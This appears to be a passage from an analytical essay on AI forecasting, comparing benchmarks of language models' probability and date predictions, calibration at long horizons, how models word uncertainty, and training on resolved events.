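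The comparison is indirect, because superforecasters last took part in 2024 and the institute has to extrapolate from their results. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving machines are being compared with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has a stake because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

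Tournaments on Metaculus avoid this problem, because people and machines forecast the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters. The bots' average score was −20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, where zero would be a tie. The latest gap is far too small to be statistically significant. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. In a separate contest open to everyone, the Summer Metaculus Cup, AI systems held five of the top ten places in August, as de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports. (He works with a company that makes one of these systems.)

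These results provide little evidence about timing because most of the questions have a single deadline. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI solved one in September. The 5% forecast gets the same score whether the forecasters thought AI would probably never solve such a problem or would probably do so in 2027 or 2028.

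The deadlines also tend to be close. According to Metaculus, all 297 scored questions in the spring tournament were about events resolving between January and May 2026. ForecastBench covers several horizons, but the announcement of parity gives results by question type, not by horizon.

Another reason for caution is that confidence about when is conditional, since it concerns the date of an event if the event happens. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved but were still behind superforecasters. His examples concern cause and effect, such as what an election result would do to the economy, so the weakness may not extend to questions like "if the city bans gas stoves, when will it do so?"

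### Probabilities and dates on separate scales

In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) tested six models on both kinds of question, using five real stories: a harassment dispute at a university library, the conflict between the US and Iran, the attempt to ban TikTok in the US, the threat to remove the computer maker Super Micro from the Nasdaq stock exchange, and the rise in US tariffs. To stop models from remembering the answers, they changed the names and moved every date in a story by the same amount, up to 180 days.

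Each model read a story up to a certain date, then answered questions about what came next. For some questions, it gave the probability that an event would happen within a given window. For others, it was given an event that did happen and had to predict the date. Both scores run from 0 to 100. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 50 on probabilities, and one who always guesses the middle of the correct 30-day period gets about 50 on dates.

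| Model | Probabilities | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.3 | 74.6 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 73.9 | 67.3 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 64.3 | 62.6 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 63.3 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 62.5 | 70.0 |

GPT-5.5 ranks first on both probabilities and dates, but among the other models, performance on one is a poor guide to performance on the other. Claude Opus 4.8 is second on dates and tied for last on probabilities. The bottom four models on probabilities rank in the opposite order on dates, although some of the differences are small.

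Claude scored low on probabilities because it was too doubtful that events would happen. It gave an average probability of about 46% to events that did happen and 16% to those that didn't, while GPT-5.5 gave about 74% and 22%. Claude could date events fairly well when the question presupposed that they would happen. A user who saw only its probabilities would underestimate how well it could predict timing.

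Wang and colleagues call the first score "calibration", but it is a weighted average of the probability each model gave to what happened. This scoring rule isn't proper, because a model can improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. They also rescored the answers with the Brier and log scores, and the models kept the same order, so the ranking probably doesn't depend on the scoring rule.

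For an event in the middle of its 30-day period, a date score of 75 corresponds to a miss of about four days, and a score of 60 to a miss of about six. These are fairly small errors, but the test covers only events within 90 days. Each answer is also a single date, so the test can't measure how well a model estimates its uncertainty about that date.

GPT-5.5's lead on dates depends on the story. It scored 84 or 85 on TikTok, Super Micro and tariffs, but 63 on Iran, where two other models beat it, and 56 on the library dispute, where it came last. The first three stories involve court rulings, filing deadlines and government decisions. Officials often announce dates for these in advance, which may explain the difference. Leaving out events in the first 30 days raises GPT-5.5's date score from 74.6 to 78.0, which suggests that dates don't simply become harder to predict the further away they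 are. With only five stories, a different selection could easily change the order of the models.

Wang and colleagues also ran the Doubao model inside three larger systems, including one in which several copies debate the answer. None improved its forecasts. The probability score fell by up to 5.8 points, while the date score stayed within 0.3 points of the original. At least for this model, more deliberation changed its forecasts of whether events would happen much more than its forecasts of when.

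An earlier test of date prediction provides little evidence about current models. *Introducing FORECAST* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) asked thirteen models for a date and a measure of confidence on Metaculus questions, such as when SpaceX's Starship would reach orbit. On a scale where 1 is the worst possible, twelve of the models had date errors between 0.97 and 1.00. The other had an error of 0.87, but it answered only four questions, and no model answered more than 26. The models were also small and already old, the earliest being GPT-2 from 2019. The test compared each model's confidence with the Metaculus crowd's rather than with how often the model was right, so it didn't measure calibration in the usual sense.

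### How long will a patient live?

Zambrano Chaves and colleagues tested whole timing distributions by giving GPT-5.6-Sol short descriptions of cancer patients and asking for the probability that each would be alive at each six-month mark up to ten years. They compared its answers with those of a random survival forest, a statistical model they trained on similar patients' records. The patients came from a public research dataset and the private records of the Providence hospital network, with five types of cancer in each.

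The language model had no special training for the task, yet its average error in predicted survival time was often close to the trained model's.

| Patients | Error of GPT-5.6-Sol (years) | Error of trained model (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, public data | 2.35 | 2.16 |
| Prostate cancer, public data | 5.52 | 6.58 |
| Pancreatic cancer, Providence | 2.93 | 2.77 |
| Colorectal cancer, Providence | 7.71 | 6.54 |

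Memorised records can't explain the results for Providence, because its data are private. However, many of the "true" dates used to calculate these errors are estimates. The language model's one clear win in the table, for prostate cancer patients in the public data, was measured largely against estimated dates. Only 35% of those patients had died, and Zambrano Chaves and colleagues had to estimate a date of death for the rest from the survival of other patients.

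GPT-5.6-Sol was worse than the trained model at predicting which patients would die sooner, with a lower concordance index in all ten groups. In the prostate group where it had the smaller error, its index was 0.75, compared with 0.82 for the trained model. A model can get a small average error by predicting roughly the typical survival time for each patient's disease, but that doesn't help a doctor decide which of two patients with the same disease is in more danger.

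The paper contradicts itself about D-calibration, the test of whether deaths fall evenly across the predicted distributions. The discussion section describes the language model as well calibrated for colorectal and prostate cancer at Providence, but the table of test results shows that the model failed the test in all ten groups, including these two, with p-values of 0.01 or less. The trained model passed in six of the ten.

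Some of these failures may be due to the size of the groups, since a test on a large sample can detect even slight miscalibration. At Providence, the trained model passed only in the smallest group, with 708 patients, and it failed in the largest, with 9,280. But sample size can't explain the difference between the two models in the public data, where every group had between about 600 and 1,600 patients. The trained model passed all five tests there, and the language model failed all five.

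The language model's average survival curves matched the real ones for about three years in the public data and five years at Providence, then fell too low, meaning that it predicted too many deaths between those points and year ten. The question's answers stop at ten years while some patients live much longer, which may add to the errors in predicted survival time. But this limit doesn't explain why the curves are too low before year ten.

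### Harder to predict, or miscalibrated?

A model can score worse at longer horizons without being miscalibrated. Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% chance to each of many events due next week and a 60% chance to each of many due next year, and the events happen at exactly those rates. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated at both horizons, but its expected Brier score rises from 0.09 for next week's events to 0.24 for next year's, where lower is better.

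Hard questions alone cannot raise a calibrated forecaster's expected Brier score above 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. A calibrated forecast p has an expected score of p × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 50%. If the average over many questions is clearly above 0.25, the forecasts must be miscalibrated.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) found averages above that limit in Freeciv, a strategy game that simulates civilizations building cities, trading and fighting. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and predicted its state at seven later points, from turn 90 to turn 270. Researchers can check such predictions without waiting years, because the computer continues the game.

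| Turn predicted | Average Brier score of nine models |
|---|---|
| 90 | 0.205 |
| 210 | 0.287 |
| 270 | 0.264 |

At turns 210 and 270, the nine models, all from 2025, did worse on average than a forecaster who answered 50% to every question. Not every model did that badly. GPT-5.1 averaged 0.220 over all seven points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 0.313. The questions came from only 11 games, so a surprise in one war could have made many forecasts wrong at once.

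Numerical forecasts from the same games give a more direct sign of miscalibration. Models had to state, among other figures, a value that a civilization's treasury had only a 10% chance of falling below. At the last two points, the treasury fell below that value about half of the time. A calibrated forecaster would give wider ranges for the distant future, so this would happen 10% of the time at any distance. The average CRPS for numerical forecasts also rose almost fivefold between turns 90 and 270, but that increase could come from greater difficulty, miscalibration, or both.

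Results from the game also suggest that the parity on ForecastBench may not extend to distant deadlines. Lee and colleagues ranked 30 models on the game's yes-or-no questions and compared this with their ranking on ForecastBench's questions about real data. The correlation was 0.63 at turn 90, 0.17 at turn 210 and 0.48 at turn 270. Models that do well on real questions are therefore likely to do well in the game at turn 90, the nearest point, but their advantage is less reliable at later turns.

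For real events, a market price can indicate how hard each question is. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) asked models to forecast events listed on Kalshi at several times before each one was settled. Both the models and the market became more accurate as the outcome approached. Several leading models were more accurate than the market when the outcome was far off, but less accurate near the end. Because the models and the market forecast the same questions, differences in question difficulty can't explain why the models fell behind.

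Over all 1,367 events, GPT-5's average calibration error was 4.2 points and the market's was 6.9. Either could still have been miscalibrated at some horizons, because errors at different horizons can cancel in a combined figure. About 76% of the events were in sport, where match dates are usually known, so the results mostly concern predictions of who wins and show little about how well either predicts when something happens.

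*LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of turning the same evidence into a forecast. In the usual method, a model reads all the evidence together and gives a forecast. In LEAP, the model looks at one piece of evidence at a time and judges how strongly it supports each possible outcome. A fixed formula then combines these judgements with a starting probability, such as the historical frequency of similar events.

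Suppose a ban on gas stoves has a starting probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Two news reports then appear, each twice as likely to be published if a ban is coming than if it isn't. If the reports are independent, each doubles the odds, which become 4 to 4, or 50%. If both are based on the same memo, they count as one report, and the probability rises only to 33%.

On the questions that Chen and colleagues used to study calibration, LEAP cut average overconfidence from 31.7 points to 15. The reduction was 13.3 points when the answer was due 7 days after the evidence and 23.3 points when it was due after 60 days. The paper's explanation is that the usual method stays confident as the evidence becomes less direct, while LEAP becomes more cautious.

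The published figures show that the usual method was overconfident at 60 days, but they don't prove that its overconfidence grew. The paper's measure of overconfidence can't be negative, so LEAP's 23.3-point advantage means that the usual method was overconfident by at least that much. The gap between the two methods grew, but that may be because LEAP improved. The questions included fact-finding tasks as well as forecasts, and the main comparison used smaller models such as GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

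The evidence for miscalibration at long horizons is fairly strong, though each source has gaps. The cancer study, the game and LEAP all show it on different material. The direction of the error isn't always the same. GPT-5.6-Sol predicted deaths too early, while the models in the game failed to allow for large losses of money, so it would be premature to correct every distant date by moving it later.

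### One event with several deadlines

A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of a strike by March can't sensibly give a 20% chance of one by June. This kind of consistency check can be done before the outcome is known, because the two answers conflict whatever happens. Yang and colleagues mention earlier work by Paleka and colleagues that tested models with consistency checks. In their example, a forecaster shouldn't give both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election.

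Yang and colleagues found that most models correctly handled nested contracts, where one outcome implies another, as a strike by March implies a strike by June. This is reassuring, but a forecaster can pass this check while almost ignoring the time between the deadlines. The ordinary forecasters in the Assad experiment would also pass, since their six-month figure was one point higher than their three-month one.

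SocietyBench comes closer to testing that. Nearly half of its probability questions ask whether the same event will happen within windows that grow from 7 to 90 days. These were the hardest questions. When Wang and colleagues left them out, the six models' average score rose 7.2 points, from about 67 to 74. That implies an average below 60 on the questions with growing windows, not far above the 50 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. By the same rough calculation, even GPT-5.5 scored only about 66 on them.

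Wang and colleagues explain that models overestimate how likely a story in the news is to continue in the near term. To test whether this tendency has any value, the researchers built a simple rule that predicts each kind of event from how often it happened in the past week. The rule scored 54.2, only slightly better than always answering 50%.

The models also gave too low a probability to events that did happen, about 60% when averaged over the six models, while a perfect forecaster would have given 100%. Events that didn't happen got about 24%. Both errors could have the same cause, though they seem at first to conflict. A model that ignores the length of the window, as people did with Assad, will tend to go too high for short windows and too low for long ones.

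The published averages can't show how a model's probability changes with the length of the window, because they combine scores for windows of different lengths and because some of the false questions describe invented events that are easy to reject. Wang and colleagues released the questions and the correct answers but not the models' individual answers, so measuring the change between 7 and 90 days requires running the questions again.

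### Revising a forecast when news arrives

On Kalshi, models seem to have responded too weakly to strong evidence. Yang and colleagues gave the models recent news and the latest market price, so a model could have roughly matched the market by copying its price. Near the end of a market, the models did worse than the market, so departing from the price made their forecasts less accurate. The researchers also noticed that models tended not to give very high probabilities when the market was almost certain.

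The second observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it covers only contracts that paid out, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will seem too cautious on those. The loss of accuracy near the end is better evidence because it covers every outcome. This loss applies to models from 2025, and Yang and colleagues attribute it mainly to markets absorbing breaking news faster.

SocietyBench allows a rough test of whether more information helps newer models. The models make forecasts at 25 stages of each story, with more of the story available at later stages. The average probability score rose from 66.7 in the earliest third of the stages to 68.7 in the latest third. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose by 5.7 points, while Gemini-3.5-Flash's fell by 5.5. The questions differ between stages, so some of these changes may be unrelated to how the models used the information.

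In a game, researchers can change one fact and leave everything else alone. Lee and colleagues gave a civilization a new form of government or 500 extra pieces of gold, told the models about the change, and then played the altered game to its end. The new information brought the forecasts closer to the outcome, on average, for each of the nine models.

A model can adjust its forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In a separate check with Claude Opus 4.5, the Brier score (lower is better) was 0.169 for the original game and 0.360 for the game with the new government, even though the model knew about the change. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. The 0.360 comes from a small pilot and may partly reflect a harder set of outcomes, but difficulty alone can't explain a score above 0.25.

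A forecaster can also revise too much by counting the same news twice. LEAP normally groups pieces of evidence that share a source and uses only one from each group. When Chen and colleagues switched this step off, LEAP's calibration error rose from 8.8 points to 15.8. Removing the starting probability raised it to 21.3 points, above the 18.4 of a model that simply reads all the evidence together. These results describe LEAP's formula and not how a model reasons by itself, but they show how much calibration can worsen when a forecast ignores base rates or counts the same news twice.

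None of these tests isolates the simplest evidence about timing, which is that time has passed without the event happening. A test could give a model the timing distributions of A and B, tell it that two years have passed without a ban, and check whether it lowers its probability of a ban only slightly for A and by almost half for B.

### Memory for past dates

To judge how long something will take, a forecaster needs to know how long similar things took. Yang and colleagues tested models' recall of 100 Kalshi events from before the end of each model's training data. Recall was best for entertainment and poor for weather and politics. Many of the weather and politics questions asked for a figure on a particular day, such as the highest temperature in Miami or the president's approval rating.

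Some models also claimed to remember events but got them wrong. Almost everything Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recall about weather and politics was false, but GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to recall.

A model can be right about what happened but imprecise about when, as one of Gemini's answers shows. Asked which song was number one in the US on July 13, 2023, Gemini correctly recalled that Olivia Rodrigo's "Vampire" had replaced Morgan Wallen's "Last Night", but it used the chart dated July 15 and treated the two dates as the same. A two-day error could matter when forecasting a contract that expires this week, though it hardly matters for a forecast about the next decade. Yang and colleagues do not establish how much such gaps in memory affect forecasts.

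## How do language models put uncertain futures into words?

Chatbots usually answer questions about the future with a sentence, and even a good forecast can mislead if that sentence leaves out how likely the event is or when it might happen. The reply "A ban on gas stoves may come in the coming years, but it remains to be seen" contains three hedges. "May" lowers the stated probability of a ban, and "in the coming years" widens the range of dates. "It remains to be seen" is true of every event that hasn't happened yet, so it adds no information and only lets the speaker avoid taking a view.

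| Reply | Chance of a ban | Date of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| "The city will ban gas stoves in 2027." | Certain | One year |
| "The city may ban gas stoves in 2027." | Lower, by an unknown amount | One year |
| "The city will ban gas stoves in the coming years." | Certain | Wide, with no last date |
| "It remains to be seen whether the city will ban gas stoves." | Not stated | Not stated |

Speakers can easily pick the wrong hedge. Forecaster A, who is fairly sure of the ban but not of the year, needs to give a wide range of dates, because "may" would suggest doubt about the ban itself. "In the coming years" gives a range with no end date, so nobody can ever show it to be wrong.

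Suppose the chatbot replies, "A ban could well come in the next few years, although the timing is uncertain." That could fit either A's or B's forecast, so the owner can't tell them apart. A more useful version of A's forecast would be "There is about a 90% chance that the city bans gas stoves in commercial kitchens by the end of 2036. If it does, there is an 80% chance that the ban comes between 2028 and 2035." This gives the probability of a ban, the last date it covers, and a range that contains most of A's timing distribution. B's version would keep the first sentence but continue, "If it does, there is an 88% chance that the ban comes in 2027."

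### A forecast from a commercial system

Forecasting systems state a probability and a deadline, but the probability can still mix confidence about whether an event will happen with confidence about when. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) tried a system from FutureSearch on a question about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. He asked how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040, and the system answered 7%.

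Its explanation gave four reasons for doubt. More than 200 viruses cause colds, and fifty years of vaccine work have failed. The project plans to bring products to market in five to seven years or more, which leaves little time for trials, approval and mass use by 2040. People may not bother with a daily nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. The US doesn't routinely measure how many colds people catch, so a real drop might be hard to prove.

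The tight schedule is a reason to expect success later than 2040. The number of viruses is more a reason to doubt that the project will ever succeed, and the lack of measurement is a reason to doubt that anyone could confirm success. The 7% combines all of these. It is consistent with a 40% chance of halving colds by 2060, with 17.5% of that chance falling before the end of 2040, or with an 8% chance by 2060, with 87.5% of it falling before the end of 2040. A donor who is willing to wait should find the project far more attractive in the first case.

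The system suggested a follow-up question about a 25% reduction by 2035, but that changes the size of the reduction as well as the date, so it wouldn't separate the two cases. A question about the same halving by 2060 would separate them. Alexander also put his question to a system from another company, Preseen, which gave 8.8%, and to a human superforecaster, who gave 5% to 10% depending on how one read the wording. Their agreement about 2040 is reassuring, but they could still disagree completely about what happens later.

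### Do the words match the model's own confidence?

Most chatbot replies contain no percentages, so readers rely on words such as "probably". Researchers call such wording faithful if it matches the model's own confidence, whether or not the model is right. Yona and colleagues proposed a way to measure faithfulness in 2024, and *MetaFaith* (2025) builds on it.

The method splits a reply into separate claims. For example, "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" makes a firm claim about his career and a hesitant one about his birth. Each claim gets two numbers between 0 and 1. Decisiveness is how sure the wording sounds. Confidence is how consistently the model gives compatible answers when it answers the same question many times. The score for the reply is

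faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

A claim with a decisiveness of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.4 therefore scores 0.5. Researchers summarise a model's performance by averaging the scores within each band of confidence and then across the bands. Otherwise, a model that was confident about nearly everything could score well without ever hedging. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) explains that on the resulting scale, 1 means wording matches confidence perfectly and 0.5 means the two are unrelated.

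Leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026). Even a score of 0.7 is only two fifths of the way from unrelated to perfect.

This measure may be too harsh on models because it assumes that "perhaps" means what people take it to mean. A model might use the word in its own way and still use it consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 sets of questions in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* For each model and set, they calculated the average confidence behind each hedge, then checked how far the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge differed from that average.

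On new questions from the same set, the average error was between 8 and 16 points, depending on the model. On questions from a different set, it was between 12 and 29 points. GPT-5's error rose from 11 points to 26, so someone who had learned how GPT-5 uses "probably" on one subject could badly misread it on another. This matters because listeners can normally adapt to a speaker by noticing how that person uses "might" and "probably".

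A small error doesn't always mean that a model's hedges are informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest errors, at 8 and 12 points, but its average confidence was nearly the same for each hedge. If a model uses "possibly" and "almost certainly" at about the same confidence, a reader can predict that confidence accurately without learning anything from the choice of word.

Most models seemed to rank their hedges in a similar order from one set of questions to the next, but much of that agreement came from sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So whether a model hedges is often informative, but which hedge it chooses is much less so. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, was an exception, with a correlation of about 0.78 either way.

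### Applying these tests to forecasts

These measurements come from general tests of question answering, which can misjudge forecasts. A model that gives a ban a 70% chance might answer "yes" every time someone asks whether it will happen. Because the tests measure confidence by the consistency of a model's answers, they would rate this model as fully confident and penalise it for saying "probably", which is the right word. A better test for forecasts would compare the wording with a probability the model states separately.

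Splitting a reply into claims is useful because whether an event will happen and when it will happen are separate claims. Suppose a model is asked ten times about a possible city ban on gas stoves, and its answers name six different years but never suggest that the ban won't happen. The model has high confidence that there will be a ban but low confidence in any particular year. A faithful reply would be firm about the ban and tentative about the year, such as "The city will ban gas stoves, possibly in 2031."

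The model could also give a wider date range. The method's standard example treats "1961" and "August 4, 1961" as compatible answers. Similarly, "in the early 2030s" is compatible with 2031 and 2032, so a model can say it firmly and still be faithful. But "at some point" is compatible with every date and would score at least as well. Because the measure rewards honesty about confidence but not precision, a model could raise its score by becoming vaguer.

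### Training models to choose better words

*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* improves wording by building a set of answers whose hedges match the model's confidence, then training the model on them so that it hedges this way by default. Such training can make a model's wording reflect its confidence more closely, but it doesn't correct the confidence itself. If a model wrongly gives a ban a 90% chance, it will still mislead the restaurant owner by saying the ban will "almost certainly" happen.

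In 2024, Band and colleagues chose a different target, linguistic calibration, which aims for a model's text to help its readers make well-calibrated forecasts of their own. In training, the model writes a passage, and a second model plays the reader, using the passage to assign probabilities to the answers to related questions. The writer's reward depends on a proper score of those probabilities. A passage containing only "it remains to be seen" should receive little reward, because it leaves the reader no better informed.

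This approach suits forecasts better than faithfulness does, because the score depends on the facts. It could also cover timing, since a reader asked for the chance of a ban by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2036 would usually give worse answers if the passage left out the date. The main weakness is that the simulated reader may not understand words as people do. If that reader takes "likely" to mean 90% and the restaurant owner takes it to mean 65%, training will adapt the wording to the wrong audience.

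Evidence about human readers is limited. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) points out that earlier studies checked their scales of decisiveness against a survey of just over 123 people and 18 expressions, such as "almost certain", "probably" and "about even". People hedge in many more ways in ordinary conversation. The paper therefore trains a small model to turn whole sentences into confidence scores, which also costs less than asking a large model to judge each one. But a single confidence score doesn't record when an event is expected, so "a ban is likely this year" and "a ban is likely by 2036" could get the same score.

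### What does "soon" mean?

Even among people, time words don't refer to fixed lengths of time. In *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025), native English speakers rated how well "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "a long time ago" described household events at various distances in the past. Each of the seven kinds of event had its own survey of 50 people. "A long time ago" got a typical rating of 0.75 out of 1 for eating a risotto a week earlier. Few people would use the same phrase for a city changing its building code a week earlier.

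*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, models the meaning of vague time adverbials relative to the type of event. Both papers cover only the past, but the meaning of words about the future probably also depends on the event. "Soon" might mean twenty minutes for a pizza and five years for a change in the law.

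A person's sense that an event is close can conflict with their own estimate of its date. Neuroscience News' *When Three Months From Now Feel Right Around the Corner* (2018) describes an experiment in which people who were thinking more abstractly than others put an event more days away, yet said it felt nearer. If "soon" expresses that feeling, a reader can't reliably turn it into a number of days.

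People also use words about probability when an event is far away. Robertson and Roberts (2023), in *Not When But Whether*, asked 651 speakers of English and Dutch to complete sentences about events between one month and five years ahead. When the instructions didn't state how certain the event was, English speakers used words such as "might" and "probably" more often for more distant events. The odds of using such a word rose by 19% for each unit on a logarithmic scale of distance (p = 0.022). The figure for Dutch speakers was 17%, and the difference between the languages was far from significant (p = 0.807), so the habit may be common to both, although Robertson and Roberts conclude that Dutch speakers don't have it.

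This habit makes sense for plans, since a trip next year is more likely to fall through than a trip next week. It can mislead when a forecast has a deadline, because an event is more likely to happen by a later date than by an earlier one. A forecaster who says that a ban "will" come by 2028 but only "might" come by 2036 has reversed the probabilities. Language models learn from human-written text, so they may have picked up the same habit, though the experiment didn't involve models.

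The tense of a verb also doesn't seem to convey how far away an event is, so a forecaster who wants to convey a date has to state it. People in the same experiment felt that the arrivals in "Ellie will arrive later on" and "John is arriving later on" were about equally distant.

### How well do models handle time words?

No study seems to have measured how models use "soon", "imminent" or "within a few years" in their own forecasts. The closest evidence comes from other tasks.

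Kenneweg and colleagues gave four older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, a list of dated household events and asked questions about them. When the questions contained exact dates, the models scored between 75% and 92%. With vague words such as "recently", they scored between 26% and 45%. The gap exaggerates the difference in ability, because the scoring for vague words depends on human ratings. If Tom ate risotto a week ago and the question is whether he did so "a long time ago", even the best possible answer, "yes", scores only 0.75. The models also had to interpret vague words, which is a different task from choosing them to describe a forecast.

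Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) found in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* that Qwen3-14B had trouble telling neighbouring periods apart. They asked it to predict how 2,000 people over 50 had answered a European survey, including a question about which period mattered most in planning their saving and spending. The options included "next year", "next few years" and "next 5–10 years". Given only basic facts such as age and income, the model mostly chose "next few years" or "next 5–10 years". When it also received each person's answers to about 175 other questions, it still chose "next few years" too often and "next year" far too rarely, although "next year" was the respondents' third most common answer.

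Garzón and colleagues suggest that the model has difficulty distinguishing time intervals. But it also chose middling answers too often on questions unrelated to time, such as how much financial risk people would accept. The answers may simply be hard to predict. On the planning question, the better-informed version predicted individual answers slightly more accurately than a statistical model trained on the survey (0.29 against 0.27, where 1 is perfect). The study is a reason to test whether models confuse "next year" with "the next few years" in forecasts, but it doesn't show that they do.

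If models do choose time words badly, they may still register how long a period is. In *Time in the Residual Stream*, Gupta and Shenk (2026) examined the internal activity of seven small models as they read about situations with time scales from one day to 500 years. The activity changed steadily with the logarithm of the time scale, a pattern that explained more than 90% of the variation on average in every model. On a logarithmic scale, one year is as far from two years as ten years is from twenty.

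A logarithmic scale suits phrases like "within a few years", where the difference between five and seven years rarely matters. For the restaurant owner, though, that difference could determine whether the current stoves wear out before the ban. Gupta and Shenk didn't study how the models word their answers, but they report a gap between representing a time scale and using it, so a model might represent the difference between a year and a decade and still write "soon" for both.

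Researchers could directly test how well a model's wording conveys its forecast. They could ask the model for a forecast in ordinary sentences, then separately ask for the probability that the event happens by each of several deadlines. People who saw only the sentences would estimate the probability for each deadline too. Large differences between their estimates and the model's at every deadline would suggest that the wording misstates the chance of the event. If the estimates matched at the last deadline but not at the earlier ones, the wording would be failing to convey the timing.

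### What do developers ask for?

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask for honesty about uncertainty in their published documents on how their models should behave. In the October version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists "expressing uncertainty" among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) says the company wants Claude to be honest and thoughtful as well as helpful. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, lists "calibrated", "truthful" and "forthright" among the qualities that honesty requires.

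A model can follow instructions about "expressing uncertainty" and being "calibrated" without separating doubt about whether an event will happen from doubt about when. If a chatbot says a ban is "very likely" and is right about that, it has been calibrated even if it never mentions a year. The Model Spec comes closer to asking for a date in the same list, where it says that users should get the information they need to make informed decisions, which for the restaurant owner includes a date. But a model has to infer this, and it may not, because "very likely" already sounds like a complete answer.

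According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a later update to the Model Spec, in August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The clarification could matter for questions such as "When will the city ban gas stoves?", because a model that answers with only a year accepts the question's premise that there will be a ban.

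### Are two numbers too many?

A sentence with two probabilities, a range of years and a last date is harder to read than "a ban is likely in the next few years". Some evidence favours plain words. Liu and Cohan cite earlier research in which people judged a model's credibility better, and teams of people and AI were more accurate, when the model expressed confidence in words rather than numbers. Readers can also respond faster and more accurately to a vague description than to an exact one when picking out an object.

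However, picking out an object is easier than planning around an uncertain date, and a vague phrase makes the owner guess the missing numbers. Plain words also help only if they have a stable meaning, and Liu and Cohan's own results suggest that models' hedges lack one.

The more serious problem with the two-part sentence is that readers can miss the word "if". In A's forecast, the 80% chance of a ban between 2028 and 2035 applies only if there is a ban by the end of 2036. The overall chance of a ban in those years is about 72%, so readers who miss the condition will overestimate it. Readers can make the same mistake with the conditional dates in the 2026 survey on artificial general intelligence.

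Giving the overall chance for two deadlines avoids the condition. A could say, "There is about a 23% chance of a ban by the end of 2028, and about 90% by the end of 2036." B would say 81% and 90%. The owner can use these numbers without multiplying, and anyone who wants the timing distribution can still divide the first by the second. The earlier deadline should match the reader's decision. For an owner whose stoves will last five more years, the end of 2031 would be more useful than the end of 2028.

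Two deadlines won't help readers who ignore them, as the ordinary forecasters in the Assad experiment seem to have done. But each of those forecasters saw only one deadline, and readers who see both in one sentence may notice the difference more easily. Researchers could test this by giving restaurant owners the same forecast as a vague phrase, as a conditional range and as two deadlines, and asking when they would convert their kitchens.

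Some questions need only one estimate. For an election on a fixed date, the chance that a candidate wins is enough. If a law has passed and only its starting date is undecided, a range of dates is usually enough.

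## Which training methods have improved models' probabilities and dates?

Careful wording can only communicate the forecast a model already has. To improve the forecast, researchers train models on how events turned out. This training has clearly improved the probabilities models give for an event happening by a single deadline. There is much less evidence on whether it improves predicted dates, and most of that evidence comes from tasks that only resemble predicting a date.

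### Training on resolved events

Suppose a researcher in June wants to train a model on whether a city banned gas stoves by March 31. The researcher chooses a cutoff date, such as January 1, and gives the model the question and some news articles from before that date. The model reasons in writing and ends with a probability. A program compares the probability with the outcome and calculates a reward, such as the negative Brier score, so that higher is better.

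A single reward is hard to interpret because some questions are harder than others. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model therefore answers each question several times, and the answers differ because it chooses its words partly at random. The training program compares each answer's reward with the group's average, then makes the reasoning behind the better answers more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely. The table shows four answers to a question about a ban that didn't happen.

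| Sampled forecast | Reward | Reward minus group average | Same difference, averaged over many questions with a 40% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.02 |
| 40% | −0.16 | +0.14 | +0.06 |
| 60% | −0.36 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| 80% | −0.64 | −0.34 | −0.10 |

The 20% forecast scores best on this one outcome, even if the ban really had a 40% chance. If the ban had come, the 80% forecast would have scored best. Over many such questions, the 40% forecast scores best, as the last column shows, because the Brier score is proper. But the differences in that column are much smaller than those from a single outcome, so a model needs many questions to learn from them.

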